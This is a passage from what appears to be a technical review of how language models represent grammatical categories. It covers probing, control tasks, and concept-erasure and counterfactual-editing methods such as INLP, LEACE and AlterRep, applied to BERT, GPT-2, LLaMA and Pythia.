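If a model builds its categories out of facts about single words, it should learn those facts before the categories. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked at saved versions of GPT-2 small from throughout its training. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word probabilities in contexts like "gave the book to the ___", then measured the distance between these averages for each pair of verbs.

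Jian and Manning dated class-level learning from the point where verbs were significantly closer to their own class than to another, and word-specific learning from the point where verbs of the same class began to differ from each other. For 35 verbs like "give" and 36 verbs of motion like "go", class-level learning began about 50 training steps earlier. For verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray" the two began together, as they did for transitive and intransitive verbs, within the first 100 steps. In a program that only counted which words occurred with each verb, word-specific learning came first. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 is biased towards abstraction.

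Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, dispute that inference. They built learners that keep a separate record for every verb and share nothing between verbs, so that no class can exist in them. One of them estimates the probability of a word t after a given verb as

(count of t + k) / (n + kV),

where n is the number of words it has observed after that verb, V is the size of the vocabulary and k sets how cautiously it learns. With V at 1,000, a single observation raises the observed word's probability from 0.1 percent to about 50 percent if k is 0.001, but only to about 0.2 percent if k is 1.

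At k = 0.001, word-specific differences came first in 99 percent of the simulations. At k = 1, class differences came first in 70 percent, although the learner had no classes. The explanation lies partly in the two yardsticks. The class test asks only whether one set of distances is reliably larger than another, however small both are, while the word test waits for the distances to pass a fixed threshold. A cautious learner meets the first condition well before the second. The order of events in GPT-2 may therefore show only that each training example changes its predictions a little. (Jian and Manning's counting program used k = 0.5, but with a larger vocabulary and verbs of unequal frequency, so the values aren't directly comparable.)

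Such a learner cannot extend anything to a verb it has no record of. Combinations that the model has never seen are therefore better evidence than the order of learning, and Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, designed an artificial language to test them. It has four classes of 50 words each, M, N, P and Q. Any M can precede any N, and any P can precede any Q. Each of the 5,000 possible pairs occurs once in the data, and a tenth of the data is kept for testing. Within about 1,000 updates, a small transformer with 32-dimensional embeddings learned to put nearly all its probability on N words after an M, in sequences whose exact pair it had never seen.

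A model could produce this result by combining categories or by remembering each word's partners separately. Each M word had appeared in training with about 40 of the 50 N words, so a model that remembered only those partners would also put nearly all its probability on N words. Memory of partners is a weaker explanation for the study's second measurement, which used artificial words that had never appeared in training. The researchers made these words by choosing points on the line between the average M embedding and the average P embedding. Early in training, points near the M end already led the models to predict N words, and points near the P end led them to predict Q words.

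In the largest model, with 128-dimensional embeddings, the pattern later collapsed. Even the exact centre of the M class no longer led to N words, while real M words mostly still did. By then the model had been trained on its 8,000 sequences about 4,000 times, far more repetition than large language models get. Still, the collapse shows that a model can continue to handle familiar words correctly after losing the general pattern, and a test with familiar words would not reveal that loss.

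### Abstraction or stored examples

Two competing accounts could explain how a learner uses new words correctly. On the abstraction account, the learner represents the class itself and only has to assign a new word to it. On the exemplar account, which the psychologist Ben Ambridge has defended for children, the learner stores the examples it has met and treats a new word like the stored examples it most resembles.

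The exemplar account easily explains Kim and Smolensky's scores and the movement of new embeddings towards known words. It also predicts the trouble with "blork", which had no similar verb to follow. That result is harder to explain on the abstraction account, unless the models had put "blork" in the same class as "cost". Neither account easily explains the missing restriction on "the asneld cat", since the models had both a class and plenty of similar words to draw on.

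The nouns taught through pictures are harder for the exemplar account to explain. Their captions were the same for singular and plural, so any resemblance to known plurals must come from what the models had learned about number across text and images. Critics of Ambridge had already objected that a learner needs some abstraction to decide which examples count as similar. Studdiford and Misra suggest that the learned embedding space, which is built up from many individual words, supplies the measure of similarity. An exemplar theorist can accept this, but then the direction that separates singulars from plurals does much of what a category was supposed to do.

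Misra and Kim speak of abstraction that arises through examples, and Houghton and Kapatsinski doubt that abstraction and examples can be separated in a neural network. Part of what a model learns about "give" is what "give" shares with "sell", so there may be no separate class knowledge to find. The two accounts still make different predictions when a new word is close to an unusual member of its class. If a new transitive verb ends up close to "eat", which can drop its object, the exemplar account predicts that the new verb will tend to drop its object too. If the model has only assigned the verb to the class of transitive verbs, the verb should keep its object, as "reject" does.

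## Reading the category out, then deleting it

If a model handles new words by category, its activations presumably contain information about categories, which researchers usually look for with a probe. If the probe finds it, they can delete the information the probe relied on and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Researchers have mostly applied both steps to parts of speech, which are coarser categories than transitive and intransitive verbs.

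### Training a probe without being fooled by it

The simplest probe is linear. For an activation h, it computes one score per part of speech, Ah + b, and predicts the part of speech with the highest score. The researcher runs the model over text tagged for part of speech, stores the activation at each word, fits A and b on most of the sentences, and tests the probe on the rest. A multilayer probe adds one or two layers of nonlinear units, which let it combine cues that a linear probe can only add up.

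A probe may be accurate because the activation contains the category, or because the activation contains only the word's identity and the probe learned from its training data that "dog" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve in the second way. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. Because these tags don't depend on grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

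A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. Hewitt and Liang measured it with 45 tags on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks that read a sentence in both directions.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
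| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The five probes score almost the same on real tags. But the large multilayer probes could learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, so their 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking a probe to ten dimensions barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags and makes memorising harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it didn't reliably help the multilayer ones.

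The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. Multilayer probes often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while linear probes more often got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe picked up separate cues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them, in which case the category came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. An untrained network running on ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3 percent, with a selectivity of 20.6. Accuracy alone shows almost no benefit from training the second layer, but the difference in selectivity suggests that probes on that layer depend less on word identity.

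Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task gives each word only one tag, which makes pure memorising the best strategy, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a trained prompt and found that this probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations contain word identity, so success on random tags need not come from the probe alone.

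Testing the probe on words absent from its training data avoids part of this dispute, because the probe cannot have memorised their tags. The random labels used as a control should also preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied activations from the reasoning steps of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the chain an activation came from. One control therefore gave all activations at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. A transitivity probe might similarly exploit word frequency, and shuffling the labels among verbs of similar frequency would show how much it does.

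### Information the model has no need for

Even if a probe is selective and works on new verbs, the model may have no use for the information the probe extracts. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained a probe to distinguish past from present tense using the networks' sentence vectors, with different verbs in the training and test sets.

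The probe was right 82.8 percent of the time for one of the networks, against 50 percent for guessing. It was right 82.9 percent of the time for the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of text with mixed tenses. Much of the information came from word embeddings trained beforehand on other text. With randomly initialised embeddings, both figures dropped to about 63 percent, still well above chance.

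In an artificial version, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it considerably better than chance. Smaller networks kept less of this information. The networks in these experiments were much simpler than a current language model. Predicting words probably does benefit from knowing parts of speech, but a probe would detect them even if it didn't.

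A selective probe also can't distinguish a category from a property that accompanies it. If most transitive verbs in the training set describe physical contact, a probe for "transitive" may be detecting contact.

### Projecting out a direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. If a model uses part of speech to predict words, deleting part of speech from its activations should make the predictions worse. To delete it they used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had developed mainly to remove gender bias from classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

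1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the category from the activations. Its weight vector w is the direction along which it tells the classes apart.
2. Multiply every activation by P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w and leaves everything at right angles to w alone.
3. Fit a new classifier to the projected activations and project again. Stop when a new classifier does no better than naming the most common category every time.
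4. Let the model continue from the projected activations and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

A two-dimensional example shows what one projection does. It uses four invented activations and a classifier with w = (2, 1), which gives verbs a positive score and nouns a negative one. Here ‖w‖² = 5, so the rows of P are (0.2, −0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8).

| Word | Activation x | Score w·x | Projected activation Px |
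|---|---|---|---|
| "reject" | (3, 4) | 10 | (−1, 2) |
| "arrive" | (5, 0) | 10 | (1, −2) |
| "rejection" | (−3, 1) | −5 | (−1, 2) |
| "arrival" | (−1, −3) | −5 | (1, −2) |

For "reject", dividing the score of 10 by 5 gives 2, so the projection subtracts 2 × (2, 1) from (3, 4) and leaves (−1, 2). "Rejection" ends up at the same point, so the verb and the noun can no longer be told apart. Both still differ from "arrive" and "arrival", so the projection has deleted the category and kept the rest of the meaning.

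This depended on a lucky choice of w. The vector (1, 0) also separates the verbs from the nouns perfectly, and training a classifier could just as well have produced it. Projecting it out sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves second coordinates of 4 and 0 for the verbs and 1 and −3 for the nouns. A new classifier that labels anything above 2 a verb gets three of the four words right, so the procedure needs a second round. That round removes the second coordinate too, which puts all four words at (0, 0) and erases everything else that distinguished them along with the category.

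Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a few unnecessary projections do less harm. But they add up, because a classifier for twelve parts of speech has twelve weight vectors, and each round can remove twelve directions.

### BERT without parts of speech

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to the last layer of BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In the first experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its initial accuracy was about 94 percent. The percentages in brackets are the accuracy a probe would get by always choosing the most common label.

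| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
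| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column, which shows the loss from removing random directions, is the first of two controls for whether the edit is specific to the property. Removing any 264 directions will hurt a model somewhat, so only the damage beyond the random loss counts as evidence about the property. The twelve-tag result looks strong, with a loss of 32 points against 4 for random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weak, because removing 738 of 768 dimensions leaves hardly anything intact.

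For the second control, Elazar and colleagues attached a small vector encoding the correct label to each projected activation, then retrained the final prediction step. If the deletion removed only the property, restoring the property should restore accuracy. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent for the twelve tags but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so deleting grammatical relations must have removed other information too. This control is easy to pass, however, because the retrained step can use the labels to compensate for losses unrelated to part of speech.

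Random labels like Hewitt and Liang's would not work as a control here, because deleting the directions that predict them deletes information about word identity. BERT needs that information to predict words whether or not it uses parts of speech.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. The rank correlation between the two was 0.085, far from significant, but six properties are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, and the deletions differed greatly in size. The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing than the correlation, because a probe could find the start of a phrase 85 percent of the time, yet deleting that information did not make BERT's predictions worse.

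In a second experiment, Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, which had to predict it from the context. This is closer to a test of how BERT combines words, because it has to infer the category from the neighbouring words. Deleting the distinction between the twelve part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while deleting random directions lowered it only to 54.6. Accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the" and from 78 to 4 on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 on nouns and from 47 to 35 on verbs.

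The errors were consistent with a loss of category information. BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". Among 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the deletion and 3,982 times after it. But when Elazar and colleagues deleted only the distinction between nouns and everything else, accuracy fell by just 1.2 points, compared with up to 0.9 for random directions. Deleting the equivalent distinction for verbs lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Most of the large overall effect therefore concerns small closed classes like determiners, and is weaker evidence about the open classes to which new words belong.

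### Deleting less

In the two-dimensional example, taking the difference between the class averages would have given the right direction at once. The verbs average (4, 2) and the nouns (−2, −1), so the difference is (6, 3), which points the same way as (2, 1). Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed projecting out this difference, a method called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. When they used it to remove gender from word embeddings, a single projection did about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

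Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, if and only if every class has the same average activation. Many edits make these averages equal, and LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the category, then undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, after which a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

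Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. Their figures for visible words, starting from 94.1 percent, considerably change the conclusion.

| Method | 45 tags: after deletion (%) | 45 tags: random directions (%) | 12 tags: after deletion (%) | 12 tags: random directions (%) |
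|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With 45 tags, INLP now failed the random control. It needed 765 directions this time instead of 585, and removing that many at random did even more damage. The two newer methods passed, with 45 directions each. They also produced much smaller effects. Deleting the twelve-tag distinction cost 32 points in the original study and 4 with LEACE. With the word hidden, the loss shrank from 24 points to between 6 and 7. BERT does seem to use part of speech, since random directions cost almost nothing in either setting, but most of the damage in the original experiment probably came from the method. (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, though they say other runs gave similar results.)

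The choice of method also affects where in the model the category seems to matter. When Belrose and colleagues deleted part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, so a researcher using it would have looked for the category in the wrong layer.

Because LEACE removes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. Doing the same with INLP would reduce the model to gibberish. An edit to one layer changes the activations in the next, so they worked through the layers in order. They fitted the eraser for the first layer, ran the erased activations through that layer, fitted the next eraser to the result, and continued to the top. They used models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, which predict the next token,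 and labeled parts of speech with an automatic tagger.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text in LLaMA 7B and from 0.62 to 3.20 in Pythia 12B. Erasing random directions added at most 0.09 in any of the seven models. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. In their own results, however, three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token, which has an error of 2.66 on the same text. Losing parts of speech should not stop a model from predicting "the" more often than rare words, so the scrubbing must have damaged something else as well.

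Overlap between directions could account for such damage, and *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes the geometry. If two directions have a cosine of ρ, deleting one shortens the other to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. A cosine of 0.6 leaves 80 percent, and 0.8 leaves 60 percent. A different edit can preserve the second direction exactly, but it has to stretch other parts of the activation, and the stretching grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1. Random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions overlap very little with any given direction, so the random control cannot detect this kind of damage. Deleting another property that the model encodes equally strongly would be a stricter comparison.

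### A few dimensions for nouns and verbs

LEACE deletes all the linear information about a category. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked instead for the smallest part of the activation that a probe needs to recover the category. They trained a multilayer probe on a projection of the activation into d dimensions and raised d until the probe came within five points of its best accuracy. Part of speech in BERT needed 4 to 10 dimensions, depending on the layer. When each word was given a random label, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, the probe needed 26 to 256 dimensions, so part of speech is encoded more compactly than word identity.

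They then deleted two of these small subspaces from BERT's last layer. A four-dimensional "nounspace" distinguished kinds of noun, such as singular and plural, and a three-dimensional "verbspace" distinguished forms of verb. They tested the model on sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either "author" or "is" hidden. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would get these wrong.

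Deleting nounspace weakened BERT's preference for "author" over "authors" but hardly affected its choice between "is" and "are". Deleting verbspace did the reverse. BERT could still predict which part of speech belonged in each gap. After the verbspace deletion, the total probability of all verbs in the verb's gap fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. When Hernandez and Andreas computed verbspace with INLP instead, that total fell to 0.38.

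This deletion is very specific, removing fewer than 1 percent of the dimensions at a single position. But it was made after the last layer, at the position of the word BERT was about to predict. BERT had already computed which form should go there. The experiment therefore locates the result of the agreement process but doesn't show how the subject's number came to affect the verb.

### Why a deletion cannot establish governance

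The BERT experiments measure which word the model predicts at the edited position. They don't test what the edited word can combine with, which is what governance concerns. Concept scrubbing does affect predictions for other words, because LLaMA and Pythia predict the next token from activations with the category information erased. But Belrose and colleagues report only the total error, which would rise just as much if the model made mistakes unrelated to categories. They call for tests on narrower concepts that check whether behaviour changes as expected.

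Better measurements would help only up to a point, because deleting a category doesn't specify another to replace it. In the earlier comma example, erasing the verb's transitivity and damaging the model both make the two scores converge. To make the scores swap, the researcher has to put in a new category instead of removing the old one.

Deletion also leaves an activation halfway between noun and verb, which may be unlike any that occurred in training. Every word in a sentence has some part of speech, so the later layers never learned to process a word without one. The model's response to such an activation may therefore be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary nouns and verbs.

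### When the deletion changes nothing

If deleting a category has no effect, the model may still be using it, because the deletion usually removes only one form of the category from one place. For example, Elazar and colleagues found that deleting phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer had no harmful effect when the word was visible, and they suggested that BERT might have finished using the information by then. When they deleted it from earlier layers, with the word hidden, the start of a phrase mattered somewhat at layers 5 and 7, and the end of a phrase mattered most at layer 6.

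Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier deletion removed. After Elazar and colleagues deleted part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on the following layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The neighbouring words still carried their own categories, and attention could bring that information back in. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), LEACE reduced the variance a linear probe could explain in one property of galaxies from 90 percent to zero, but after a single attention step the property was nearly as decodable as before. (That eraser worked on the average over all positions, so individual activations may have kept some of the information.) Concept scrubbing guards against rebuilding, but it is a much larger intervention.

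Linear erasure leaves nonlinear information in place even at the layer where it operates. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from word embeddings fell from 100 to 49 percent after 35 rounds of INLP, but a small multilayer probe still reached 85 percent. A language model's layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to recover such information too.

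Information about grammatical category can survive erasure if it is encoded differently for each word. Suppose that in some dimension "walk" has the value +1 as a noun and −1 as a verb, while "hunt" has −1 as a noun and +1 as a verb. Nouns and verbs both average 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but a later layer can still recover the category by combining the value with the word's identity. Houghton and colleagues measured a word-specific component of this kind, and in their data it was larger than the component that all verbs share. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) accordingly distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of a task. To delete "verb" thoroughly, a researcher would have to equalise the noun and verb averages separately for each word, which requires examples of every word in both uses.

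Checking whether category information remains after an edit requires training a new probe. If the edit only halves the activation along some direction, the original probe may fail, but a new one with doubled weights along that direction can recover all the information. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves this more generally for edits that shrink directions without removing them. The new probes should include a nonlinear one, and the researcher should also run them on later layers and neighbouring positions.

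Recent methods try to erase the nonlinear part too. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) train a multilayer probe and move each activation in the direction that makes the probe fail, but only along directions in which similar natural activations already vary. They retrain the probe every eight rounds because a new one often recovers information that the last one missed. Across 13 language models and three concepts, the strongest version left less recoverable information than earlier methods for the same loss of accuracy on other properties. It also returns a vector of the original size. A competing method, Obliviator, does not guarantee this, which makes it hard to put the erased activation back into the model and test the effect. Avitan and colleagues evaluate their method with probes, so its effect on a model's predictions is still unknown. It is also impossible to prove with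 a finite set of probes that no information is left. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept against every possible nonlinear probe, without badly damaging the rest of the activation, is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

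## Changing one category into another

Replacing a category tests more than deleting it, because the grammar determines how the output should change. If a researcher changes the model's internal category for the subject of "The author is happy" from singular to plural, the model should prefer "are". Damaging the category can lower accuracy on a two-way choice to 50 percent, but can't easily lower it to zero, because a model that is wrong every time must still distinguish singular from plural.

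### Reflecting an activation across a boundary

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a replacement method called AlterRep. It starts from the m classifiers that INLP fits, which are at right angles to one another, but where INLP discards the part of the activation they read, AlterRep reverses it:

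1. Split the activation h into one component h_w for each classifier w and a remainder h_N that none of them reads.
2. Choose the new value. Reverse every component that its classifier reads as the old value.
3. Multiply all the components by a strength α and add the remainder back.

In symbols, h′ = h_N + α Σ s_w h_w, where s_w is −1 for components that need reversing and +1 for the others. This guarantees that all m classifiers predict the new value.

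In the invented activations from the deletion example, "reject" was at (3, 4). Its component along the classifier's direction, w = (2, 1), was (4, 2), and deleting that component left (−1, 2). Turning the verb into a noun with α = 1 gives (−1, 2) − (4, 2) = (−5, 0), which changes the score from 10 to −10. The real noun "rejection" was at (−3, 1), with a score of −5, so the edit goes in the right direction but too far. With α = 4, the value Ravfogel and colleagues used, "reject" ends up at (−17, −6), with a score of −40. A probe would classify this as a noun with high confidence, but the model's later layers may never have processed anything like it. Replacing the component with the nouns' average component, (−2, −1), would have moved "reject" exactly to the position of "rejection".

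### Relative clauses in BERT

Ravfogel and colleagues edited BERT's representation of whether a word is inside a relative clause, a clause that modifies a noun. This property depends on the word's position in the sentence, not on the word itself, but it affects how words combine. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the main verb "is" falls outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". If BERT treated the main verb as inside the clause, it should make the verb agree with "officers" and prefer "are".

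The sentences used to fit the classifiers were all in the past tense, where these verbs have the same form in the singular and plural, so the classifiers were unlikely to learn number by accident. The same words appeared inside and outside relative clauses, as in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". For the test, the researchers hid "is" or "are", edited the activation at that position in one layer, and measured the wrong word's share of the two words' combined probability.

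In BERT-base this share was about 8 percent before the edit. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the share by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Marking the verb as outside, which was correct, lowered the share by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, but the share had little room to fall. On the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the same edit lowered the share by up to 16 points.

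The edit should matter only when the two nouns differ in number. In "The officers that love the skaters are nice", both nouns are plural, so the verb is "are" whichever noun it agrees with. Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant change in such sentences, or in sentences without a relative clause. Editing ten random subspaces of the same size didn't produce the predicted pattern. The effect of the edit therefore depends on the other noun, as the two-column prediction requires, but it is smaller than predicted. Even at layer 7, the correct verb received more than three quarters of the combined probability of the two verb forms in BERT, so the scores moved towards each other without swapping.

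Directions fitted on one kind of relative clause also worked on others, such as "the conspiracy that the employee welcomed" and "the conspiracy welcomed by the employee", though less strongly. BERT-base seems to encode both something these constructions share and something specific to each. Probes could detect the clause with over 90 percent accuracy in every layer above the embeddings, but the edits had the predicted effect only in layers 5 to 8. As with linear erasure, this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information in the other layers. At α = 8, errors also rose in the control sentences, perhaps because the edit pushed the activations too far from normal ones.

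### Turning a singular subject into a plural one

Hao and Linzen (2023) got a much larger effect from almost the same edit in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*. They fitted eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then reversed the sign of BERT's coordinates along those directions and made them four times as large. The test sentences had the form "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with the main verb hidden.

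Before the edit, BERT ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one 91.7 percent of the time. After an edit to every position at layer 8, it ranked the wrong form higher 84.6 percent of the time. Singular and plural subjects had largely exchanged verb forms, which is the swap the two-column test is meant to detect. An edit that only favoured "are" would have left about half the answers correct in a test with equal numbers of singular and plural subjects.

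Editing every position also changes the activation from which BERT predicts the verb, so the edit might have supplied the answer directly. Editing only the subject at layer 8 left BERT correct 57.5 percent of the time, but this average combines two kinds of sentence with different results. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows that the author is singular, and editing the subject alone had no effect. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows this, and editing the subject at any layer from 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. This is the best evidence for governance in the experiment, because editing a noun changed the form BERT predicted for a verb several words later.

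The same directions had no effect in layers 10 to 12. When Hao and Linzen fitted new directions at the main verb's position and edited layer 12 there, accuracy fell to 7.6 percent. Information about grammatical number has already reached the verb by these layers, as in Hernandez and Andreas's deletion experiment.

To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Reversing eight random directions multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts words, by 52.8 on average. The relative-clause study compared only "is" with "are", so it could not have detected such damage from its random subspaces. Hao and Linzen got similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different starting points.

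The experiment covers one template and one pair of verb forms. Singular and plural are also finer categories than those in the comma example. A plural noun is still a noun, and the edit changes which verb form goes with it, not whether it can have a verb.

### Measuring completeness and specificity

A replacement can fail by leaving the old category partly in place or by also changing other things. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both failures with probes that were trained on separate sentences and not used to build the edit.

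Edit completeness is how closely the new probe's reading matches the intended one. For a replacement, it is the probability that the probe gives to the new value. For a deletion with two possible values, the intended reading is 50–50, so completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the probability of either value. Edit specificity is how little the edit changes the readings of probes for other properties. It equals 1 minus the change in the probe's probabilities, divided by the largest change possible. (Canby and colleagues call this selectivity, but it has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and specificity S:

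R = 2CS / (C + S).

Suppose an edit is meant to make "rejected" intransitive, and afterwards a probe gives "intransitive" a probability of 80 percent. Completeness is then 0.8. A second probe, for tense, gave "past" 90 percent before the edit and gives it 45 percent afterwards. That is half of the largest possible change, so specificity is 0.5. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is about 0.62. An edit that did nothing would have a specificity of 1. If the first probe gave "intransitive" 5 percent after that edit, reliability would be about 0.10, whereas an ordinary average would be about 0.53.

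Canby and colleagues tested six methods on subject number in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia. Two methods, INLP and RLACE, delete number. RLACE searches for the subspace whose removal most impairs a competing classifier. The other four methods, AlterRep and three gradient methods (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack), replace one number with the other. The gradient methods train a multilayer probe and then adjust the activation, within a fixed limit, so that the probe predicts the new value. The table gives results for the last layer, with each method at the strength where it was most reliable.

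| Method | What it does to number | Completeness | Specificity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replaces, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replaces, gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replaces, gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replaces, gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

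AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers here, so the difference in their results comes from reversing the component instead of discarding it. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion may have scored low on completeness partly because the probes were unreliable on activations with no number, which they had never been trained on. The scoring also somewhat favours replacement, because a replacement can go far past the boundary and still count as complete, while a deletion has to land on the midpoint.

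No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues took this as a hint that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers, yet Hao and Linzen's linear edit worked well in layers 0 to 6. Hao and Linzen edited the subject's representation, while Canby and colleagues edited the representation at the hidden verb's position, so the best method may depend on the position as well as the layer.

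The specificity scores cover only one other property, the number of a noun such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys", so an edit could score well and still change the verb's meaning or tense. Reliability also doesn't measure whether a category governs how the model combines words. At most of the strengths tested, AlterRep in the last layer reduced BERT's accuracy on verb forms from 98.6 percent to nearly zero, but that edit comes after every layer in which words could interact, so it only shifts the output.

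A more recent method makes this limit easier to see. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, and reports higher reliability than earlier methods, using an edit that needs no probe. The edit moves the activation in the direction that most increases the score of a target word such as "are" relative to a word such as "is". In the last layer, that direction is just the difference between the vectors the model uses to score the two words.

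This edit would change the output even of a model that had no internal category for number. In the comma example, it could make a comma likely after "After the politician rejected", but nothing in the method would make a comma less likely once "the bill" followed. Khorasani and colleagues present the method partly as a way to control generated text, which doesn't require the edit to work through a category.

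### Tense over a whole sentence

An edit whose side effects look small at one word can have larger ones as the model keeps writing. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) changed tense and aspect in sentences generated by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. (Aspect distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving".) They used steering, which here meant adding a fixed direction for the desired tense or aspect to the activation at the last position at each step. They then used probes to classify the finished sentences.

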